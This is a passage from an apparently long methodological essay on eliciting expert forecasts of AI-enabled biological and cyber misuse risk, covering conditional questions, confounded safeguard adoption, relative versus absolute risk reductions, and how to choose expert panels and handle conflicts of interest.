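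But she has also learned that AI progress on this test was at least five years ahead of her expectations. When she answered 1.5%, she may have been picturing a general leap in AI, with the test result as one sign of it. If the result arrived without the rest of the leap, 1.5% is too high. On the other hand, an early match gives attackers more time before the end of 2028 and gives models more time to improve, which would make 1.5% too low. The early result shows that respondents were poor at predicting when AI would reach the threshold, but it doesn't test their predictions about what would follow.

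The Forecasting Research Institute's two summaries of the study also date the condition differently. In the memo, the condition is that AI achieved the test result in the first quarter of 2026, while in the post it is that someone performed the evaluation in that quarter. A model that had passed the threshold a year earlier clearly satisfies the condition in the post, but an expert reading the memo might have imagined that AI had only just reached the threshold.

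The institute told TIME in 2025 that it planned to survey the same experts again. Meanwhile, after o3's result, it put a similar question to 77 other superforecasters and specialists as part of a study about a laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that this panel's median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question covered a broader outcome that included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Their answers don't refute the earlier panel, because these people may never have agreed that the virology test mattered so much. But the answers make it harder to treat 1.5% as what specialists in general now believe.

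The later survey also shows that a median can obscure wide disagreement. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The 95% confidence intervals in the institute memo's chart of capability scenarios are for the median. They indicate how precisely a survey of this size estimates the median and can be narrow even when the experts' answers differ widely.

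None of this directly affects the estimate with safeguards, because the experts gave their 0.4% on the assumption that AI had enabled many non-experts to make influenza virus, which o3's test result doesn't establish. The 1.5% estimate rests on a different assumption, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the two measures would lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. Readers of TIME's article could easily make that mistake, because it gives both figures without mentioning that their assumptions differ.

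### What "mitigated" meant to 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a larger panel a much less precise question. In three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated whichever of 24 kinds of AI risk they knew about. For each kind, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

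The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The definition gives no further detail about the measures, who takes them or when.

| Kind of risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
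|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are averages across the experts who rated each risk. The number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5, and no risk's chance fell below 5%. Average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, dropped by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk.

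Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP spent on mitigation, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning even specialists would not know. They concede that experts may therefore have imagined different packages of policies. One expert might have taken a "pragmatic" effort to mean voluntary testing by a few companies, while another might have taken it to mean licensing laws in every major economy. Describing the effort as "cost-effective" also partly answers the question, because an effort that reduced no risk would not be cost-effective.

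The fall in severity was statistically significant for all 24 risks, so experts consistently gave lower answers when told to assume mitigation. They might have done this whatever they thought of any particular measure. The drops were similar for problems as different as environmental harm and weapons development. Perhaps pragmatic efforts would help about equally with both, but it seems at least as likely that many experts applied a general discount because some effort was being made. The larger falls in the chance of catastrophe mostly occurred where that chance started high, and Saeri and colleagues say that their design can't distinguish risks that are easier to reduce from risks that had further to fall.

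The researchers did not set out to evaluate mitigations, and they name a separate Delphi study of individual measures as possible future work. The drop from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks reasonably summarizes how much these experts expect from deliberate effort in general, but it does not help a developer choose between a misuse classifier and identity checks.

### How a safeguard that halves the risk can appear to raise it

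Companies and governments don't adopt safeguards at random, so an expert who assumes that they have adopted one can infer something about the circumstances in which they did so. This is a problem even if the condition is perfectly precise.

Suppose a safeguard always halves the risk. The world may be safe, or it may be dangerous, perhaps because many capable groups are planning attacks. Nobody knows for sure which, but companies have some idea and are much more likely to adopt the safeguard if the world is dangerous. All the numbers here are invented.

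| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Annual risk without the safeguard | 4% | 0.2% |
| Annual risk with the safeguard | 2% | 0.1% |
| Probability that companies adopt it | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The probability of adoption is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Of this, 0.18 comes from the dangerous world, so if companies adopt the safeguard, the world is dangerous with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The risk given adoption is 0.69 × 2% + 0.31 × 0.1%, or about 1.4%. If companies don't adopt it, the world is dangerous with probability 0.02/0.74, or about 3%, and the risk is about 0.3%.

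An expert who answers both conditional questions correctly will therefore say that the risk is almost five times as high with the safeguard as without it. Anyone who subtracts one answer from the other will conclude that the safeguard is harmful, although it halves the risk in both worlds.

A decision maker needs to know how imposing the safeguard, whatever the state of the world, would change the risk. Imposing it leaves the probability of a dangerous world at 0.2, so the risk is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.48%. If someone rules it out, the risk is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.96%, which is twice as high because the safeguard halves the risk in both kinds of world. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(harm | adoption) is the probability of harm after learning that adoption happened, and P(harm | do(adoption)) is the probability after making it happen.

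The distortion can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If companies adopt it with probability 0.1 in the dangerous world and 0.9 in the safe one, perhaps because they tend to adopt it only when the world is calm and well governed, the risk is about 0.15% given adoption and 2.8% otherwise. The safeguard appears to remove 95% of the risk when it removes half.

Both kinds of reasoning could affect answers about DNA screening. One expert might think that governments rarely pass such laws without a serious scare, and raise her estimate. Another might think that governments able to agree on screening would also be good at detecting outbreaks, and lower his. The institute's survey partly guards against this by assuming the same AI capability with and without the measures, so experts can infer nothing more about AI capability from their adoption. In the invented example, experts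 told that the world was dangerous would give the right answers, 4% and 2%. In the survey, though, adoption could still be a clue to other things, such as how many people are planning attacks.

### Asking about imposed adoption

The remedy is to give a reason for adopting or not adopting the safeguard that is no evidence of how dangerous the world is. For example, a question might read: "Assume that on 1 July 2027 a court ruling on an unrelated matter happens to oblige every AI company to use this classifier. Until that date, everything happens as you would otherwise expect." In the companion question, the ruling happens to forbid the classifier.

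Researchers often add "with everything else held fixed" to the question, but experts who take this literally will ignore how people and companies react to the safeguard, and will usually overestimate its benefit. The number of would-be attackers on the day of the ruling should be the same in both questions, but later behaviour should be allowed to differ. Some attackers may switch to a model from a country where the ruling doesn't apply, and a company may release a more capable model because it now considers release safe.

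An imposed safeguard may also perform differently from a voluntary one. A company that never wanted the classifier might run it at the loosest setting the ruling allows, so the question should also specify the setting. Experts may also find an arbitrary court ruling so odd that they go back to imagining why companies would really adopt the safeguard. Asking for written reasons helps to detect this. For example, an expert who writes that "there must have been an incident" has assumed a reason for adoption that the question ruled out.

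Researchers can also ask each expert how likely each kind of world is and what the risk would be in each, with and without the safeguard, then average over the worlds themselves. In the invented example, each expert would have to give five answers rather than two. This approach also works only if the researchers have thought of the relevant difference between the worlds.

The ordinary conditional answer, 1.4%, is still the right one for an insurer who is setting premiums and knows only that companies have adopted a safeguard. Companies deciding whether to adopt it should compare 0.48% with 0.96%.

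### Scoring answers that may never come due

Forecasters usually learn how good they are from scores. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, and otherwise they have to discard it. They could score the experts' 0.4% only if the world reached the 50% scenario and adopted both measures. They then couldn't score the forecast for the same scenario without the measures, because the measures would be in place in 2028. The effect of the safeguards is the difference between the two answers, so researchers can never score it against an observed outcome.

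As in the toy model, years without a catastrophe are weak evidence, so even a forecast whose condition holds would take a very long time to test. It would take about 270 consecutive epidemic-free years to favour an annual risk of 0.4% over one of 1.25% by ten to one. Questions about imposed adoption are even harder to score, because the condition is not met when companies adopt a safeguard for their own reasons.

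Some researchers who study decision markets, where people bet on what would follow from each available choice, suggest sometimes choosing by lottery so that forecasts about every option have a chance of a fair test. An AI company could do something similar by giving a stricter classifier to a random half of its accounts and counting successful misuse in each half. This would score forecasts of the bypass probability, but not forecasts of deaths, which are too rare. Forecasts about biosecurity laws probably could not be tested this way either, because governments are unlikely to choose laws by lottery.

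Researchers can also score the same people on related questions whose answers will be known soon. The institute asked one such question, about when AI would match the virologists, but a poor answer about timing is only weak evidence that the same person's conditional estimates are inaccurate.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome. The researchers who proposed it include Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who both worked on the biorisk survey. Each forecaster tries to predict the median answer of another group of capable forecasters and earns more the closer they get. Since that median is always available, the method works even for imposed adoption, and it gives people a reason to think hard about a question whose answer will never be known. But it rewards agreement, so it can't correct a mistake that both groups share. In January 2025, a forecaster who expected AI to match the virologists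 within months would have lost money under reciprocal scoring if the other group, like the survey's median respondent, had answered "after 2030".

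## Asking for the relative reduction or subtracting two risk estimates

Researchers can estimate a safeguard's effect by asking experts what fraction of the risk it would remove, as GovAI did when its respondents rated two policies relative to open release. They can also ask for the risk with and without the safeguard, as the biorisk survey did, and subtract. A perfectly consistent expert's answers would imply the same effect either way. But most experts are very unsure how large the risk is, and subtraction can carry that uncertainty into the estimated effect even when the uncertainty has nothing to do with the safeguard.

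### What cancels in the toy model

In the toy model, expected annual harm is N × s1 × H without a safeguard and N × [b × s1 + (1 − b) × s0] × H with one. Dividing the harm with the safeguard by the harm without it gives the share of the risk that remains. N and H cancel:

Share remaining = b + (1 − b) × s0/s1

If U is the uplift, s1/s0, then the relative risk reduction, the fraction of the risk that the safeguard removes, is

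Relative risk reduction = (1 − b)(1 − 1/U)

With b = 0.2 and U = 5, this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, as before. An expert can give this answer without any view on the number of attempts or the deaths per successful attack, the parameters with the least evidence.

The factor 1 − b is the share of attackers the safeguard stops, and 1 − 1/U is the share of the risk that comes from AI help. Even a perfect safeguard can't remove more than 1 − 1/U of the risk.

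| Bypass probability | U = 2 | U = 5 | U = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48% | 76% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 48% |

U has to be the uplift for real attacks, not for a study task. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. With b at 0.2, setting U to 5 gives a reduction of 64%, while setting it to 2 gives 40%.

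The cancellation is exact for expected harm, but not for the probability of at least one successful attack. If attackers would succeed twice a year on average and a safeguard cuts this by 64%, the probability of at least one success falls from 86% to 51%, a relative reduction of only 41%. For events as rare as those in the toy model, the two reductions are almost equal.

### What subtraction does to wide estimates

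Suppose an expert's median is 1,000 deaths a year without the safeguard and 360 with it, and each 90% range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. If both distributions are lognormal, the logarithm of each estimate has a standard deviation of ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40. The logarithms of the medians differ by ln(1,000/360), or 1.02.

If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference between the logarithms has a standard deviation of 1.40 × √2 = 1.98. The safeguard then appears to raise the risk when the difference falls at least 0.52 standard deviations below its median, which happens about 30% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is 1.40 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)), which shrinks quickly as ρ approaches 1.

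| Correlation of the log errors | Chance that the safeguard appears to raise the risk | 90% range for the risk with the safeguard, relative to the risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.01 to 9.3 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.08 to 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 0.17 to 0.75 |

Few experts who give these estimates believe there is a 30% chance that the safeguard is harmful. A safeguard can do harm, for instance by hampering defenders, but the 30% here comes only from treating the errors in the two estimates as unrelated. If the expert has overestimated the number of attackers, both of her estimates are too high. A correlation of 0.95 means, roughly, that shared causes like this one account for 95% of the variance in each logarithm.

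Modellers can make the same mistake in a simulation if they draw new values of N and H for each scenario. Halstead and Righetti calculate the damage that AI adds by subtracting one wide estimate from another. The width of such a difference depends heavily on whether both scenarios use the same draws for their shared parameters.

The expected number of deaths prevented is about 1,700 a year whatever the correlation, because it is the difference between the lognormal means, which are about 2,660 and 960. The median reduction does depend on the correlation. If the errors are independent, it is only about 500, although the two medians differ by 640.

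### Which risk the percentage refers to

Experts asked about "the fraction of the risk" that safeguards remove need to know whether this means the total risk or only the risk that AI adds. In the biorisk survey, the median risk estimate falls from 1.25% to 0.4% with both model safeguards and DNA screening. The survey's medians imply a 68% reduction in the total risk but an 89% reduction in the risk that AI adds.

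In the toy model, the corresponding figures are 80% and 64%. The fraction of the AI-added risk that a safeguard removes is 1 − b, so asking experts to estimate it amounts to asking them about bypass. A company can reasonably use this fraction to measure how much of its own product's harm it has prevented, but a health ministry choosing between AI safeguards and vaccine stockpiles needs the reduction in total risk.

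The 89% is also less reliable than the 68%, because the 0.3% baseline allows for futures with more capable AI and so is not a forecast of the risk without AI assistance. If the experts would have put that risk at 0.1%, AI would add 1.15 percentage points and the measures would remove 74% of that increase. DNA screening could also stop people who never used AI, so some of the reduction may be a reduction in the baseline risk.

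### Why the medians can mislead

Both percentages come from group medians, and the difference between two medians need not be the median of the experts' differences. Three invented experts reproduce the survey's medians exactly:

| Expert | Risk without the measures | Risk with the measures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| B | 1.25% | 1.0% | 20% |
| C | 5.0% | 0.1% | 98% |
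| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% |

Calculating the reduction from the median of each risk gives 68%, although two of the three experts expect 20%. Other answers with the same medians could give a typical reduction of 90%. We can't tell from the medians alone which reduction is closer to what the real experts believed.

Using means avoids the problem for absolute reductions but not for relative ones. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) points out that the difference between two means equals the mean of the differences, but that this does not hold for ratios. The mean risks in the example are 2.25% and 0.5%, which imply a 78% reduction, but the three experts' relative reductions average 46%. Researchers should therefore calculate each expert's reduction before summarising the group.

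### The case against asking for a fraction

A relative reduction leaves out the size of the risk. In the toy model, a 64% reduction prevents 640 deaths a year, but it would prevent less than one if the risk were a thousandth as large. A company needs to know roughly how large the risk is to decide whether a classifier's benefit justifies turning away biologists, and experts who estimated only the relative reduction may never have thought about the size of the risk.

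Asking for a fraction also encourages round numbers. Someone who thinks a safeguard is very good may say 90% without considering 95% or 99%. Those answers sound similar, but out of 1,000 expected deaths they leave 100, 50 and 10. Asking how much of the risk remains makes the difference more obvious.

The formula also fails if the safeguard changes N, because N then no longer cancels. In the toy model, if the safeguard discourages a quarter of attempts, the reduction rises from 64% to 73%. If the company trusts the safeguard enough to release the AI model more widely, and attempts rise from 20 to 30, the reduction falls to 46%. An expert can allow for such reactions in her fraction, but nobody will know whether she did.

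N and H also don't cancel when a safeguard reduces the risk from some attackers by a larger proportion than others. Suppose a safeguard removes 80% of the risk from individuals and 10% of the risk from organised groups. The safeguard removes 59% of the total risk if individuals account for 70% of it beforehand, but only 31% if organised groups do. Two experts who agree on the safeguard's effect on each group could therefore give different relative reductions because they disagree about how much of the risk comes from each.

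### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied how people react to relative and absolute risk reductions, usually in descriptions of a drug's benefit. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* reviewed 35 studies. People perceived a relative reduction as 0.41 standard deviations larger than the equivalent absolute one and found it 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive. They did not understand it better, and health professionals reacted much as consumers did. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed over 100 studies and also found that relative differences influenced people more than absolute ones.

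The effect can be large. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, 68% of general practitioners said they would accept a medication described as cutting their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% would accept it when the same benefit was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second description also gave the chance of avoiding death instead of the risk of dying, so the relative format may not explain the whole gap.

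These studies are a good reason to state the baseline whenever a report gives a safeguard's relative reduction. They are weaker evidence about elicitation, because they tested how people react to numbers, not how people estimate them. Also, none of the studies in Cochrane's review involved policy makers.

An experiment on the BBC's news website comes closer. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) asked 189 readers who had been told only that eating mushrooms halved the risk of mild cognitive impairment to estimate the absolute risks. The true figures were 19 and 9 in 100. The readers' median estimates were close, at 17 and 9, but their individual errors were typically 11 and 6 percentage points. Readers who had seen the absolute figures had a median error of zero, although they only had to remember them. So people who agree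 on a relative reduction can have very different baselines in mind. The accurate medians are less reassuring for AI misuse, because readers have some everyday experience of memory problems in older people, but nobody has comparable experience of AI-assisted epidemics.

If a relative effect stays the same when the baseline changes, a developer can apply one elicited reduction to many different estimates of the risk. Medicine also offers evidence on whether it does. In an example that Colnet and colleagues take from trials of blood-pressure treatment, treatment cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in patients with a baseline risk of 20%, so the absolute reductions were 0.6 and 8 percentage points. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* notes that relative effects are on average more consistent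 than absolute ones.

But this is only a tendency. *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu and colleagues, 2021) examined 20,198 meta-analyses and concluded that neither the risk ratio nor the odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p) instead of p, always carries over from one baseline risk to another. It was a reply to researchers who argue that the odds ratio does, as in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022). For rare catastrophes, the two ratios are almost equal, so the choice between them hardly matters, but either could still change with the baseline.

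*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats the argument that a risk ratio can't stay constant over widely varying baselines, because a probability can't exceed 1. A safeguard could still cut every risk by the same fraction, but this ceiling limits uplift. An attacker who succeeds half the time without AI can have an uplift of at most 2. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that the largest state teams could develop an elite exploit at 95% in their baseline, so further AI help could raise it by a factor of at most 1.05. A safeguard that blocked all of that help would remove at most 5% of the risk from those teams.

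Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting how an effect varies with factors such as baseline risk. For AI safeguards, that means asking experts about each class of attacker separately rather than applying the reduction estimated for hobbyists to states.

### Asking both ways and returning contradictions

Each form of question supplies something that the other lacks, so a researcher can use both:

1. Define the outcome, the period, the class of attacker and the safeguard.
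2. Ask for the expected harm without AI help, with AI help but no safeguard, and with both.
3. Later in the interview, ask: "Of every 100 deaths you would expect without the safeguard, how many would still happen with it?"
4. Calculate the reduction that the answers in step 2 imply and show it to the expert beside the answer from step 3.
5. If the two disagree, ask the expert which answer to change and why, and keep both the original and the revised answers.

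The wording in step 3 avoids the confusion between percentages and percentage points that affected the BBC experiment. Farmer and colleagues asked readers who had seen the fall from 19 to 9 in 100 how large the reduction was, and later recognised that both 53% (the relative reduction) and 10% (the absolute reduction) were reasonable answers. The researcher should also do the arithmetic in step 4, because in one study cited by Farmer and colleagues, only 28% of people could identify a medicine's absolute benefit from the baseline and the relative change.

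Suppose an expert expects 450 deaths a year without AI help, 1,000 with it and 500 with the safeguard added. Asked directly about the reduction, she then says that only 10 of every 100 deaths would remain. Her risk estimates imply a 50% reduction, but her direct answer implies 90%. A 90% reduction would leave 100 deaths a year, fewer than the 450 she expects without AI help.

She may have been thinking of the AI-added risk, where the safeguard removes 500 of 550 deaths, or 91%. In that case, the researcher only needs to correct the denominator. Or she may expect the safeguard to discourage people who would otherwise have attacked without AI, which the toy model leaves out. If she has no such reason, at least one of her numbers is wrong. The researcher shouldn't average 50% and 90%, because neither explanation supports a reduction of 70%.

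The binned damage estimates in the worm survey were still implausibly high after respondents corrected them, so a check like this can't be relied on to fix a mistake that affects all of an expert's answers.

Once the answers agree, the researcher can multiply the risk without the safeguard by the share of it that remains with the safeguard. For example, the expert from the subtraction case might keep her tenfold uncertainty around 1,000 deaths but give the remaining share a median of 0.36 and a 90% range of 0.2 to 0.65. The estimated risk with the safeguard is still very uncertain, but if the share is also lognormal, the safeguard appears to raise the risk in only about 0.2% of draws.

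## Choosing the experts

Estimating the parameters of a misuse model takes expertise in several fields. An engineer who builds misuse classifiers may know how often harmful requests get through, but not what an epidemic costs. Researchers therefore need to work out who can answer which question before inviting anyone.

### Drawing up a coverage table

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) describes a procedure for choosing experts. Organisers first write a profile of the knowledge that each parameter requires, separating essential knowledge from desirable knowledge. They then use a matrix to check that the panel as a whole covers every profile. Statistical skill is only desirable, because organisers can train experts to express uncertainty as probabilities.

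EFSA's worked example concerns bacteria on an imported food. The organisers decide that practical experience with the food matters more than theoretical knowledge of the bacterium, so they look for people in border control, transport and food processing as well as in universities. By the same reasoning, someone who has supervised beginners in a laboratory may judge an amateur's chances of success better than an eminent virologist who works only with other virologists.

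A coverage table for the toy model applied to biological attacks might look like this. The last column describes an invented panel halfway through recruitment.

| Parameter | Essential experience | Where to look | Recruited so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Studying or investigating people who plan attacks | Terrorism research, police, intelligence analysis | Nobody |
| Success with and without AI | Watching novices attempt laboratory work | Teaching laboratories, teams that run uplift studies | 5 |
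| Bypass probability | Building or testing safeguards on AI models | AI companies, testing firms, universities, government institutes | 1, employed by the developer |
| Harm given success | Estimating deaths or losses from outbreaks | Epidemiology, health economics, insurance | 2 |

This panel of eight has nobody who studies attackers, and its only safeguard expert works for the company whose safeguard the panel is judging. The organisers should look for three or four people who know about attackers or safeguards instead of accepting a sixth biologist. They also need a test for each area of expertise, such as "has run at least one safeguard evaluation in the past two years", because almost anyone who works on AI risk can claim to know something about safeguards.

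Another option is to let experts choose which questions to answer, as the Delphi study of 24 AI risks did with its 272 participants. This is easier for the organisers, but experts may be more likely to choose risks they already think are serious.

### Deciding which rows matter most

Few projects can convene a full panel for every parameter. EFSA recommends using a simple calculation to identify the important ones. It warns that organisers who pick them by intuition generally choose badly, because a parameter's importance depends both on how strongly it affects the result and on how uncertain it is. For the calculation, the organisers make a rough estimate of each parameter with a margin of error. They then calculate the model's result at the bottom and top of that margin, leaving every other parameter at its rough estimate. The larger the difference between the two results, the more important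 it is to elicit that parameter properly.

Here is that calculation for the toy model, with invented margins:

| Parameter | Rough estimate and margin | Difference in deaths prevented per year | Difference in relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 ± 10 | 640 | 0 |
| Bypass probability | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 160 | 16 points |
| Success with AI | 0.005 ± 0.003 | 960 | 30 points |
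| Success without AI | 0.001 ± 0.0005 | 160 | 16 points |
| Harm given success | 10,000 ± 5,000 | 640 | 0 |

Researchers estimating how many deaths the safeguard prevents should first look for people who understand how well attackers would do with AI help, then for experts on attackers and epidemics. If they only need the relative reduction, they can leave out the last two groups. If the safeguard were new and its bypass probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, that parameter would matter most for the relative reduction, changing it by 32 percentage points across that range. If they are comparing two safeguards that protect the same AI model against the same attackers and differ only in how often people bypass them, they should put nearly all their effort into finding people who can judge bypass.

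### Who took part in the AI studies

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI recruited its panel. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a track record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. Few people know both AI and cybersecurity, and the task was long. For one model of a ransomware attack, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a range and a written reason for every one. The experts went through at least two rounds over weeks or months.

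| Study | Invited | Took part | How the organisers found experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues on cyberattacks | 43 experts | 9 experts | Track record or earlier studies |
| Halstead and Righetti on worms | 33 people in all | 8 experts, then 4; 13 superforecasters both times | Available and easy to reach |
| Forecasting Research Institute on biorisk | Not stated in its memo | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | Leading laboratories, a research consortium, workshops, think tanks |

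At least 13 of the 33 people invited to the worm survey were superforecasters, so at most 20 were experts. The experts' response rate in the first wave was therefore at least 40%, about twice SaferAI's 21%. The worm survey was less demanding, but its organisers also approached people they could easily reach, who may be more likely to take part and to share the organisers' views.

None of the three panels covered every parameter. SaferAI's cybersecurity experts estimated the number of attackers and the damage per attack as well as the chance of completing each step. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't exceed 1 while the other quantities have no ceiling, which may explain the difference. The experts may also have known less about criminal recruitment or the cost of lost business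 than about breaking into networks. In the worm study, Halstead and Righetti recognised that economists were better placed to estimate damages, but they recruited none and made the estimates themselves.

In the biorisk survey, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. So 35 of the 46 reported laboratory expertise, which is good coverage for a question about whether amateurs could make a virus. But the experts also estimated how much measures against jailbreaking would reduce the risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute's memo does not report how many of them had built or tested such a measure. Some of those the institute recruited at workshops on AI and biosecurity may have done so, but if not, the estimate of a 0.4% risk with safeguards depends on what biologists believe about AI engineering.

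SaferAI also tried to work around the shortage of experts by simulating some with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its human panel covered only one of the nine cyber models, the one on ransomware. For the other eight, Claude produced estimates while playing five invented cybersecurity experts. When the simulated experts also estimated the ransomware model, their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of other quantities were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suspect that the five characters were too similar, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between five people with different careers.

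### What refusals can do to the result

A low response rate can bias a panel if people's opinions affect whether they take part; otherwise it only makes the panel smaller. Opinions probably do affect participation in expert panels, because someone who thinks AI-assisted attacks are a serious danger has more reason to spend weeks on a survey about them than someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

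Suppose 22 of the 43 experts SaferAI invited had thought AI gives attackers a lot of help and the other 21 had thought it gives little. If seven of the first group and two of the second had accepted, the panel would have had a large majority for one view, and readers could not have told from the nine answers that the invited experts were almost evenly split.

Refusals can also remove the best-informed people, whatever their opinions. Intelligence analysts may know most about who plans attacks but be unable to discuss it. AI companies may forbid employees to discuss weaknesses in their safeguards. Elite exploits sell for millions of dollars, so the people who develop them have little reason to answer a survey that pays about $700.

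Organisers can take a few easy steps to learn how experts who decline or drop out differ from those who stay. They can put one question to everyone who declines, such as whether the risk is above or below 1% a year, and compare the answers with the panel's. They can also record the reasons for refusing. When people drop out between rounds, as half of the worm survey's experts did, organisers can use the earlier answers to check whether those who left had given higher or lower estimates than those who stayed. With eight people, this check would detect only a large difference, but the worm model's main results depend on the four who remained.

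### Experts with something to gain

A developer's staff know its safeguards best, but they gain if the panel concludes that the safeguards work well. Other experts have interests too. Contracted testers may want the developer to hire them again, though finding a serious flaw can also build a tester's reputation. A vendor of screening software gains if the threat looks large and its product looks effective. Campaigners for stricter rules gain from high estimates of the remaining risk, as do researchers whose grants depend on funders taking the danger seriously. Researchers who have already published an estimate may not want to contradict it.

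EFSA's independence rules distinguish an interest, which is any stake in the matter, from a conflict of interest, which exists when people are in a position to exploit their professional role for personal or corporate benefit. The rules apply to members of the scientific panels and to outside experts who only attend a hearing. Experts must submit detailed declarations of interest and keep them up to date, and EFSA publishes them.

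Published declarations may be incomplete. In *Exposed* (2011), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 11 of the 20 experts on EFSA's food additives panel had conflicts of interest, and that four of them had failed to declare work with an industry-funded institute. In *recruitment errors* (2017), the group argues that people with financial conflicts should not sit on panels at all. It regards a conflict as evidence that the organisation recruited the wrong person, not that the person is dishonest. For intellectual commitments, it would instead publish them and choose a panel with diverse opinions.

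The argument for excluding experts who work for the developer is stronger for AI safeguards than for most subjects. There is little data to check a biased estimate of the bypass probability against, and readers who know that an expert works for the developer still can't tell how far to adjust her estimate. She can also influence the other experts. If she confidently tells the panel that almost nobody gets past the classifier, removing her estimate afterwards does not remove the effect of her remark on theirs.

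The argument for including experts with a stake in the result is that excluding them may leave nobody who knows the answer. A company's engineers may have seen thousands of attempts to misuse its model, while outside testers have seen only their own. A strict rule could also exclude most of the field, since many independent researchers have worked for an AI company, been paid to test its models, or received grants from donors who worry about AI.

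If organisers include experts with a stake in the result, they should publish the result with and without them. Suppose five independent experts estimate the bypass probability at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and three of the developer's employees estimate it at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The median is 0.15 for all eight and 0.3 for the independent five. With an uplift of 5, the safeguard removes 68% of the risk using the first median and 56% using the second. If the developer would make the same decision either way, it hardly matters whether the employees are excluded. If not, the organisers should find out whether the employees have seen evidence that the others haven't. The comparison should use estimates that the experts gave before any discussion, so that the employees could not have influenced the others.

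The US nuclear regulator's guidelines for earthquake hazard studies show how to use insiders' knowledge without counting their opinions. They distinguish "proponents", who argue for a particular earthquake model, from "evaluators", who must weigh all the competing models impartially, and "resource experts", who supply and explain data. A safeguard study could likewise have the developer's engineers present their test results and answer questions, but leave the estimates to people with no financial stake. This seems the best default when the panel is judging a particular company's product, provided the company also shares its unfavourable results. When experts have a weaker interest, such as a foundation grant, it is more suitable to disclose the interest and compare the results with and without their estimates.

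EFSA also recommends separating the people who run an elicitation from those who use its results. A separate steering group can choose the experts and plan the procedure, so the risk assessors can judge the results independently. In the worm study, the same two researchers wrote the briefing, built the model, made their own estimates and interpreted everyone else's. That is normal for a pilot, but it would be a weakness in a study that a company used to justify a release.

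### How many experts, and what superforecasters add

If organisers could draw experts at random from a field, four would be too few, because there would be a 1 in 8 chance that all four estimates would fall on the same side of the field's median. With nine experts, the chance would fall to 1 in 256.

Experts in a small field read the same papers and can make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of n experts is only as accurate as the average of 1/(0.3 + 0.7/n) independent ones. Four experts are then equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, nine to 2.6, 46 to 3.2, and a panel of any size to at most about 3.3. Adding a few people who have different sources of information therefore helps more than adding dozens with the same background.

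Panel size is best counted separately for each parameter, including only the people qualified to estimate it. If only one member of a twelve-person panel is a safeguard expert, the bypass probability effectively depends on one person's judgment. Five people per row would be a reasonable aim for the toy model, which means 20 people, or fewer if some can cover two rows.

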